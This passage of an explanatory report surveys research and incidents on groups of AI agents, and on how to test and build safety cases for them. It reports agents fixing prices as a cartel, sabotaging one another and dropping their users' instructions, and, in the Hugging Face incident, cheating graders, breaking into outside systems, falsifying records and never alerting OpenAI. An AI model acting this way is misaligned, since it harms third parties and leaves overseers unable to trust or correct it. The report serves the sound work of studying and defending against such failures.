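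For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group in this way. Temporary pressure could also push a group into the trap. In one run on a question about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new position after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents made no lasting difference. De Marzo and colleagues describe the number of agents needed to tip a group as small, although the 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group of 85.

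"Misaligned" here means only that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would choose after an even start, whether or not that side is harmful. Dolan describes a related study in which the questions had clear right answers. Models that always judged simple images correctly when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had given them, especially if those participants were described as scientists or judges.

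Group size can also change the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in pairs, chose between two words, and earned points if their choices matched. Some groups strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, some reversed it, and some developed a preference that individuals lacked. For example, a Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Some groups became fully predictable with two agents, others only with around 10,000. Testing five copies of a model may therefore reveal little about how 500 will behave.

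Anthropic found that groups can also fail to use what their members know. Suppose four of the manufacturer's agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know that the first supplier is cheaper and faster, but only one knows that the first supplier's bolts failed a strength test. To choose correctly, that agent has to mention the test and the others have to change their minds. In 400 trials per model on problems like this, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups on other models did worse than a coin toss because the facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong option.

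Agents need to judge when to trust a source and when to doubt it, so making them more sceptical would not be a complete remedy. The groups with a hidden fact needed to trust a lone dissenter. In a separate test, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making correct decisions about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models, which needed to doubt their sources more, fell to 62%.

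### Crowded queues and matching prices

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Making frequent requests often makes sense for one agent but is useless when every agent does it. Computer networks have long dealt with similar congestion by making each machine wait a random time before trying again. Random waits would also make copies of the same agent act at different times. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it notes that success would depend on the model and its instructions.

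A forum seems to help agents divide up some kinds of work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents specialised without anyone assigning roles, and those running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and were told to search only the core code. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

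But communication did not always produce variety. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another. In another trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name.

Similar agents can also collude instead of competing. Anthropic set up a market where three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market normally undercut one another to win customers, which pushes prices down towards cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

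Anthropic reports that agents also colluded without any direct channel, by matching prices to the penny on a public board. This evidence is weaker, because sellers with equal costs can also end up with equal prices under fierce competition, and Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above cost. Collusion without a direct channel is still plausible, since the Cournot market test found it between firms that could not message each other. The agents coordinated very well from the sellers' point of view, so their cartel would be counted as a success in a study that measured only agreement.

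### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions made agreement difficult. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, blocked one another's access and hid what they were doing.

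Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. Conflicts between agents running on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, meaning all three agents accepted a resolution. In many successful runs with various models, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

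The 98% figure counts how runs ended, so it includes some in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. A company could suffer damage before such a truce. The terms of a truce could also be a problem, because the agents may decide by themselves whose instructions to ignore. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

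Besides better coordination between the agents, an ordinary check for conflicting assignments could have prevented the dispute, since all three were working on one shared program. A supervisor, or whoever assigns the work, could easily run that check.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

Some failures are much less common in newer models, which can reach a consensus in larger groups. Mythos 5 also did far better than earlier Claude models at using hidden facts and ending conflicts. Anthropic still concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. It notes that its Mythos models often locked out other agents before making peace, and that more capable agents can take forceful action faster.

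Anthropic's results show that capability helps agents coordinate, at least among copies of one model. The evidence is less encouraging for agents that are strangers to each other. Hayler and colleagues found that two small models played the cat-and-dog game correctly while several much stronger ones did not. Among newer models, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

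Training that improves a model can also make its copies' errors more alike. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models rated highly. In a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, but the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.47 to 0.75, so a second opinion from a copy became less useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies this concern to simulated financial markets, where agents that make the same mistake move prices together and then react to those price changes.

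Anthropic does not break down its queue and pricing results by model, so it is unclear whether newer agents flood systems less or collude less. The skills that help agents reach a truce, such as predicting what others will do and proposing terms they will accept, would also help them keep prices high. Running the truce and pricing tests on the same models could show whether the agents that reach a truce fastest are also the quickest to collude on prices.

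## Incidents and observation of agents in use

In an experiment, researchers choose the task, the number of agents and when to stop. Agents in use may run for longer and in larger numbers, do real damage, and behave in ways that nobody thought to test. Observing them can reveal failures that experiments miss. Observation is less useful for explaining those failures, because there is usually no similar group of agents working under different conditions to compare them with, and the records are often incomplete.

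### Agents in ordinary businesses

Everyday business use has so far produced little evidence about nested governance or emergent coordination, because companies still seldom connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues base this picture of company use on consultations for which they thank only ten people, so it is rough at best.

One likely reason is that agents are still unreliable at work that is hard to check, and a company that has to check everything one agent does gains little from letting that agent instruct another. Coding tools may be the exception because software can test code automatically and catch mistakes quickly, whereas a qualified person has to judge legal work.

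Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés run by Andon Labs, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. Andon's Lukas Petersson said that the agents hire staff and have passed government labour inspections with no human making the decisions. His account doesn't show how often the lead agent catches the other agents' mistakes.

### An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

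Andon Labs and Anthropic had earlier tried something similar on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius to get approval for financial decisions.

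Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash, the supervisor, approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts because it gave up the whole payment. The fall in discounts alone was therefore a misleading measure of how well the supervisor worked.

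Cash also missed things that Claudius missed. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. They sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" when left alone.

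The shop became profitable, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite the manager. Claudius had also received a newer model, better tools for tracking costs, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and the staff had grown tired of pressing it for bargains. There was no second shop with the same improvements but no manager, so the manager's effect can't be separated from the others.

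Anthropic gives much of the credit to the checking procedure. It also thinks a separate agent for custom merchandise helped by letting Claudius concentrate on food and drink. This fits the experiments in which clear rules worked better than a chain of command. However, Project Vend used models that are now old, and it had only one supervisor, overseen only by people.

### The Hugging Face incident

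The most dramatic example of emergent coordination so far was unintended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some found a way to communicate with each other, and many of those then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

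The agents tried to pass their tests by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Many of these tasks were impossible. The agents looked for ways to fool the grading program and aimed to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

Nobody assigned roles, but the agents divided the work and formed a hierarchy. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with more computing budget left. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

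The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Once, when a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from a copy, and the owner later thanked it. The rules did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one posted under another's name by mistake, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

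These rules helped the agents work together but did little to stop them from doing harm. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the other had no authority to give it. Agents did veto a plan to email a member of the public, and some refused to take part in the attack at all. But none alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

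The group was also wrong about its main problem. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so days of further work could not have improved their scores. As with the false contact list in AI Village, many agents made the same mistake because they trusted the same source.

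Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They think the group achieved several things that no single agent could have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. However, the group found no general way to fool the grader during the period studied. The incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale, but it gives no reason to expect that they will do so around aims that people would approve of.

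### Why the incident does not test layered oversight

OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left out some of the safeguards that protect its public products. The tests had no layers of AI supervisors, so the incident cannot show whether such layers would have stopped the agents.

OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records and estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

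These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards, and the company had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for the investigation. Replaying old records also cannot show how the agents, which were already working on ways to falsify the records of their actions, would have reacted to live monitoring.

The human layers were in place but did not work well. Other staff had noticed the messages in May, but the leaders who could have acted on these warning signs did not know their significance when they handled a related security problem on 5 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

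OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping by default makes sense because agents can do a lot of damage while people are working out what an alert means.

Wijk and colleagues had a problem that any human supervisor of a large group of agents would face. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that some had been deliberately misleading. About 7% of the records also contained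 entries that the original agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

### How the Cooperative AI Foundation reads it

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group made its members' misconduct worse. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson also concludes that a strong drive to score well in one situation was enough to cause the misconduct, without a secret goal that the agents pursued everywhere. When one copy goes wrong in a situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so showing that agents have no lasting hidden goals would not rule out correlated failures.

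Anderson cautions that the agents that joined the message board may have been the ones most willing to misbehave, since an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack took part in it. That rate could reflect strong peer pressure, or it could reflect which agents found the board. A fairer test would compare these agents with others that had the same impossible tasks but no way to communicate. Anderson adds that it was still unclear how much alignment training the models had received.

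A more speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. The incident gives this mixed support. Agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but the group stayed focused on cheating in its tests. Some agents did take at least a small step towards broader aims. OpenAI found that they stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

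The problem does not seem limited to OpenAI. Anderson notes that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories, though this case seems less serious.

Training agents to be more suspicious of one another might help, but it could cause other problems. Anthropic trained models to resist hostile agents and to do well in business. In a simulated vending market, these models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

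### A social network with little teamwork

Moltbook, a social network for agents, had far more participants than the Hugging Face incident but much less coordination. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) covers 90,704 agents on Moltbook over three weeks in early 2026. About 93.5% of them were barely active.

Yee and Koh looked for collaboration in 60,045 technical discussions. They counted a discussion as collaborative if it involved at least three agents and five comments and lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 discussions, less than 0.3%, qualified. They scored the quality of each from 0 to 1 and treated a score of at least 0.5 as success, which only 11 achieved. On average, the collaborative discussions scored clearly worse than similar threads by single agents.

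The low count of collaborative discussions is more convincing than the quality scores. Code, tests and valid syntax made up 70% of the score, so agents that solved a problem in plain words would have scored badly. Yee and Koh also acknowledge that discussions with many participants may have been about harder problems. Among the collaborative discussions, the successful ones averaged 21 participants, compared with 9.4 for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra agents only hinder the work.

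It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents. Software usually wakes agents on Moltbook at regular intervals, and their timing becomes less regular when a person prompts them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this timing to trace the site's most famous episodes, in which agents seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity, and concluded that people had driven most of them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) similarly notes that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe.

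*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers Moltbook's first eight months and finds many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. These patterns can appear in a crowd with no shared goal, so they do not contradict Yee and Koh.

### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, watched a small group much more closely. They gave six agents their own virtual computers and access to a chat server, and gave most of them email accounts. They then invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had very broad permissions, against the advice of the software's developers. The study was designed to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are.

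The agents rarely took the initiative. They could schedule their own work, but they usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. When a researcher told two of them to keep replying to each other, they did so for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol during that time, and then stopped by themselves.

Some of the agents' cooperation was useful. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. After they compared notes, Doug warned that the researcher seemed to be probing their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory, so it may not have outlasted that conversation.

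The same two agents benefited less from agreeing with each other when they received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. They checked by messaging that account, got a reply that all was well, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. They happened to be right, but if the account had been stolen, the second agent would have added no protection.

The study also gives a real example of why nested governance has to control who can edit the rules. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but always gave in eventually after the researcher reworded them. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents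 to shut down. It also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked, which gave the attack a way to spread.

### Why coordination appeared in some places and not in others

The number of agents does not explain the difference, since Moltbook had about 75 times as many as the Hugging Face incident. The table compares conditions that may matter more.

| | Hugging Face incident | Moltbook | *Agents of Chaos* | Project Vend |
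|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 | 90,704 | 6 | 3 |
| Models | About 95% ran on one model | Mixed and unrecorded | Two models | Manager and shopkeeper shared one |
| Common goal | Pass tests that seemed impossible | None | None beyond people's requests | Run a profitable shop |
| Human direction | Almost none after the start | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |
| Coordination | Extensive, with a hierarchy | Very little | Occasional | Roles assigned by people |

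The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a strong reason to cooperate, because they were stuck on similar problems and one general method of cheating would have helped all of them. An agent on Moltbook, by contrast, gained little by helping a stranger debug a program.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed that the agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to follow, perhaps because sender and reader were copies of the same model doing similar work. This fits the laboratory finding that copies are good at agreeing. The message board let the agents build on each other's work, and many had enough budget to run for days.

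Training probably mattered as well. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. Serious cases became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. This comparison follows one model through training, so it is better evidence than comparing Moltbook with OpenAI, where almost everything differed.

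Capability is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. The Moltbook data and *Agents of Chaos* date from early 2026, while the main model in the July incident was a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. Newer models might have coordinated better on Moltbook too, or Moltbook might still have given them no reason to coordinate.

For a company, the conditions its agents work under are probably a better guide to the risk than the number of agents. The manufacturer might have 50 purchasing agents, all copies of one model, that share a file and have orders none of them can fill during a shortage. Those agents would have more in common with OpenAI's agents than with the 90,000 on Moltbook.

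## What evidence would justify trust

Incidents show how groups of agents fail, but seldom whether a particular safeguard would have prevented the failure. Testing a safeguard requires a trial, and few designs have had a demanding one. The table places the main designs on the five grades of testing, from 1 (described only) to 5 (monitored in use).

| Design | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Bengio's assurance layers | 1 | They report no trial |
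| Alignment Flywheel | 1 | Two demonstrations of its parts, with no comparison on real agents |
| Sandboxed economy | 1 | Nobody has tested the whole market |
| Polycentric governance in open environments | 1 | Much of the shared infrastructure does not exist |
| Organic alignment | 1 | Softmax's first game gives agents the shared goal that they should develop themselves |
| Bonds with random audits | 2 | Simulated with learning agents that are not language models |
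| Ladder of overseers | 2 | Researchers tried single steps with real models but only calculated the results for whole ladders |
| Medical hierarchy | 3 | Beat single models and rival teams on most question sets |
| Institutional AI | 3 | Reduced collusion in a market of two firms |
| Guard that checks a file's original permission | 3 | Blocked every violation in a small trial |
| Ripple Effect Protocol | 3, barely | Three to five trials per configuration, all on one old model |
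| Shared principles for agents that are strangers | 3 | Reduced failures in some simple games |
| Meta-governance | 3, in part | The designers compared parts of it with a baseline and report deployments, but no outsiders attacked the whole |
| AI manager over an AI shopkeeper | 5, without 3 or 4 | Ran in a real shop, with no similar shop for comparison |

No design has reached the fourth grade. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked a group of agents, but those agents had no system of supervisors or penalties to defeat.

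A low grade means that there is little evidence for a design, not that there is evidence against it. A guard for one file is much easier to test than a market, so narrow designs tend to score higher. New designs also tend to start with low grades. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), for example, sets out rules, measures and a test procedure for groups of agents, but leaves the full empirical study to later work.

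### A test that a design could fail

If the manufacturer wants to know whether two layers of supervisor agents make its purchasing agents safer, it first has to decide what result would count against the supervisors. Under the trace-based framework, a single run fails if agents break any monitored rule, even if the output looks useful. The manufacturer also needs a failure condition for the group, because the agents can buy too much together even when no single order is bad. It might decide that the design fails if their combined purchases exceed the factory's needs by more than 10% in any week.

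A measure without such a condition can give a perfect score even when every trial fails. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) covers 1,445 trials in which a language model managed machine learning experiments under a system of controls. The records were 100% complete on all six tasks, including for a set of 120 trials that all failed. Complete records help investigators, but they are not evidence that the work was sound.

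Writing the condition down in advance stops testers from changing it later. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their predictions before running their main experiment on shared failures, and they reported that one of the predictions was wrong.

A test that only compares the same agents with and without supervisors is too easy to pass, because almost any check catches something. A fairer test compares the supervisors with whatever simple control the company would otherwise use, such as a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers. If two layers of supervisors do no better than that, they are not worth their cost. The test also has to count the good orders that go through, because a supervisor could avoid approving bad orders by blocking every order.

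The test should use agents from several developers, because the suppliers' agents will come from several too. It should also use about as many agents as the company plans to use, since a group of hundreds can settle on different behaviour from a group of five. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, warns that changing an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Testers should therefore reword the instructions and see whether the results hold.

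Testers should put pressure on the group as well as on its members. The Gradient Institute suggests withholding important data from some agents, giving agents contradictory goals, cutting off tools, and adding a malfunctioning agent. One of its invented examples fits the manufacturer. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to conserve cash. The second starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Testing only with forged invoices would not reveal this workaround.

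Someone other than the designers should test the system. Designers know which attacks it can handle, and they usually have a deadline. The Gradient Institute recommends that the people attacking the system in tests work independently of the developers or have incentives to find real problems.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails at a true rate of *r*, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, they need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

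(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*r*

In the POLIS experiments, agents under a detailed written rule committed no violations in 384 episodes. If those episodes were independent, we can be 95% confident only that the violation rate was below about 0.8%. At a rate just under that limit, a company that makes 1,000 payments a day would make nearly eight bad ones daily.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails | Bad payments at that rate, with 1,000 payments a day |
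|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | 1 every 100 days |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is already large enough to show that a failure happens less than once in 100 trials. But the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so a benchmark of that size provides little evidence about rare disasters.

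A single failure also increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail and 77 if one does. Testers who planned for 45 may be tempted to find a reason not to count the failure. Adding trials after seeing the result also weakens the guarantee, unless the test plan allowed for this from the start.

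Many bad systems can pass small tests. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required robot skills to complete 100 runs without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass that test 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass 13% of the time. One skill that had no aborts in its test aborted when the researchers later reused it.

Testers can run fewer trials by planting harmful orders. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is harmful. If the supervisor misses fewer than 1 in 100 harmful orders, then fewer than 1 in 100,000 orders are both harmful and approved. Testers can show this with 299 planted orders, if the supervisor catches them all, instead of 300,000 ordinary ones. This works only if the planted orders resemble real harmful ones and the share of harmful orders stays at 1 in 1,000, which an attacker could easily change.

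Running many trials can be cheap. All 5,280 POLIS episodes used about $3 of model time, so 300,000 would cost about $170. Writing enough different scenarios would be much harder. Group failures that take weeks to develop are even harder to test for, because one trial might have to simulate a month of purchasing by the whole department. At that length, 300,000 trials would cover 25,000 simulated years. Counting failures probably cannot show that slow group failures are that rare, so a company that needs such a guarantee has to get it from hard limits or proofs.

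### Trials that repeat one another

The 384 POLIS episodes consisted of 96 scenarios, each run with four models. If the four models always passed or failed a scenario together, the episodes count as only 96 independent trials, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.8% to 3.1%. If the correlation between their failures was 0.5, the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives 384 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 154 trials, which puts the limit at about 2%.

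If no agents fail in a test, testers have no failures to compare and cannot tell which of these figures is right. They have to estimate the correlation from harder tests in which agents do fail.

The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. When the POLIS tasks were reworded, agents broke the same detailed rule 1.7% of the time, about twice the limit that 384 independent trials would seem to guarantee.

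Published results often omit the information needed for this arithmetic. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at one task, while a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials. A reported 0% without the number of trials is even less informative, and it may be a small rate rounded down.

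### Testing in stages

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report recommends four stages of testing, each of which exposes the company to more potential harm than the one before:

1. In simulation, the real agents work in an artificial environment with their tools, messages and controls. Testers can add agents until the group's behaviour changes, and they repeat each run because the same start can lead to different outcomes.
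2. In a sandbox, the agents face realistic conditions but have no connection to the outside world.
3. In a pilot, the agents handle a small amount of real work under extra human oversight.
4. In full deployment, the company monitors known failures and keeps looking for new ones.

Benchmarks help in the early stages by testing the skills each agent needs. A forecasting agent, for instance, should read "105K" and "105,000" as the same number. Red teams can then plant one misread figure in a simulated supply chain and measure the total loss after the purchasing, production and shipping agents have acted on it, as well as how long a manager takes to trace the loss back to that figure. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests that introduce late replies, corrupted results and missing agents at the points where agents hand over work, to see whether the group contains a fault or amplifies it.

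Success at one stage of testing is limited evidence of success at the next. Simulations are often too short for agents to adapt to one another, and the extra people in a pilot may quietly fix coordination problems that will return when they leave.

The Gradient Institute suggests allowing for this with a safety factor. If 0.1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 10, the company should plan for a 1% failure rate in use. The size of the factor is a judgement, and if no simulated runs fail, the estimate is zero however large the factor. After 384 runs without a failure, it would be safer to multiply the upper limit of 0.8% by 10 and plan for a failure rate of up to 8%.

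Agents still need monitoring after deployment because real systems have weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. When he told it to undo this, it could not. A pilot deployment limits how many such actions happen before someone notices, but does not make them reversible.

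### What testers cannot yet measure

Reid and colleagues list several evaluation problems that no company can solve just by being more careful. Even within one organisation, it is hard to define the system being tested, because agents and connections change during use. Agents also adapt to one another, and the number of possible situations grows very quickly as agents join. Existing benchmarks therefore rely on simplified simulations, which leave out much of what happens in use.

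The problem gets worse when several organisations are involved, because the manufacturer cannot put its suppliers' agents in a sandbox. It can test against stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but these may behave quite differently from the suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues propose shared arenas where firms enter their agents and everyone sees the results. Those results are probably the most useful evidence now missing, since collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only among agents with different goals. However, firms might enter better-behaved agents than the ones they deploy.

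In open environments, an unknown agent may hide what it can do. If it does, no number of tests can prove that it lacks an ability, though one example is enough to show that it has it. Test results also go out of date. A booking agent that passed when tested with a handful of other agents may, six months later, compete with dozens from many providers.

Records of real failures could fill some of these gaps, but public databases mostly contain incidents that caused visible harm. Companies have little reason to publish the subtler failures they catch internally, though these would be the most useful for designing tests. Lu and Bengio want common formats for safety evidence, so that organisations and countries can share records of near misses without revealing commercial secrets.

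### Proving that a group is stable

Proofs could replace some of these trials. Engineers who build power grids and robot fleets try to prove that a system is *stable*, meaning roughly that it returns close to its intended state after a disturbance. A stable purchasing department would not respond to a jump in demand with ever larger swings in its orders.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed research that adds language models to networked control systems. They found that work on groups of agents almost never certifies that the group remains stable when a model changes the agents' roles or connections. Of the areas surveyed, this one had the heaviest use of language models and the least analysis of stability. Du and Chan do not claim that the survey is complete, so it may have missed some proofs.

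Du and Chan recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor over a fast, conventional controller that engineers have already proved safe. For example, an ordinary program could compare the stock of bolts with a target each morning and order the difference. The language model could change only the target, and only to a value between 1,000 and 3,000. If it set the target 500 too high, the program would order 500 extra bolts and then stop.

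In Du and Chan's general version, if the controller is stable and the model's errors stay below a limit, the system stays within some distance of where it should be. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's decisions. They call this a template rather than a theorem because designers have to prove that both conditions hold for each system.

Limiting each agent's errors does not keep the group's total error small. If 200 purchasing agents each set a target 500 bolts too high, the company buys 100,000 extra. Software that also limits total orders would prevent this but could not guarantee that the agents share the permitted amount sensibly.

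### A safety case for the purchasing agents

Companies in other dangerous industries combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The arguments are easy to neglect. Suppose a supervisor agent catches 97 of 100 planted bad orders. That supports the claim that it will catch most real ones only if the planted orders resemble real ones, so the safety case also needs an argument that they do.

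The manufacturer's main claim might be that its agents can order parts and pay registered suppliers without a person approving each order. The table breaks this into smaller claims.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| No combination of agents can pay an account outside the supplier register | A check of the group's pooled permissions, enforced by software | Good, if the list of permissions and their effects is complete |
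| Agents cannot get round the payment guard by editing what it reads | Attacks by outsiders | A small trial of a similar guard |
| A supervisor agent catches most bad orders that pass the fixed rules | Planted bad orders, with and without the supervisor | Indirect, from medical questions |
| A second supervisor catches most of what the first misses | The same test with one layer and with two | None |
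| The agents together do not overbuy or set off swings in orders | A stability proof, or long trials at full scale | None at full scale |
| The agents wait for approval as a group | Trials of the whole group | None, only a mathematical model |
| The agents stay safe when suppliers start using agents | Joint tests with agents from several makers | None beyond small games and markets |
| People can stop the agents before serious harm | Unannounced drills | None until the company runs them |
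| The case still holds after a model update | A method for deciding which tests to repeat | No accepted method |

The last claim is especially hard to support because, as Lee and colleagues point out, companies often rent their models from a developer, which may change them without notice. A safety case for a bridge can stay valid for years, but a change to the model could invalidate the manufacturer's at any time.

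The manufacturer could limit its main claim to the more modest one that the agents make no more bad payments than its clerks did, since many AI systems replace human arrangements that nobody ever certified. To support that, it would need to know how many bad payments the clerks made, and it may never have counted.

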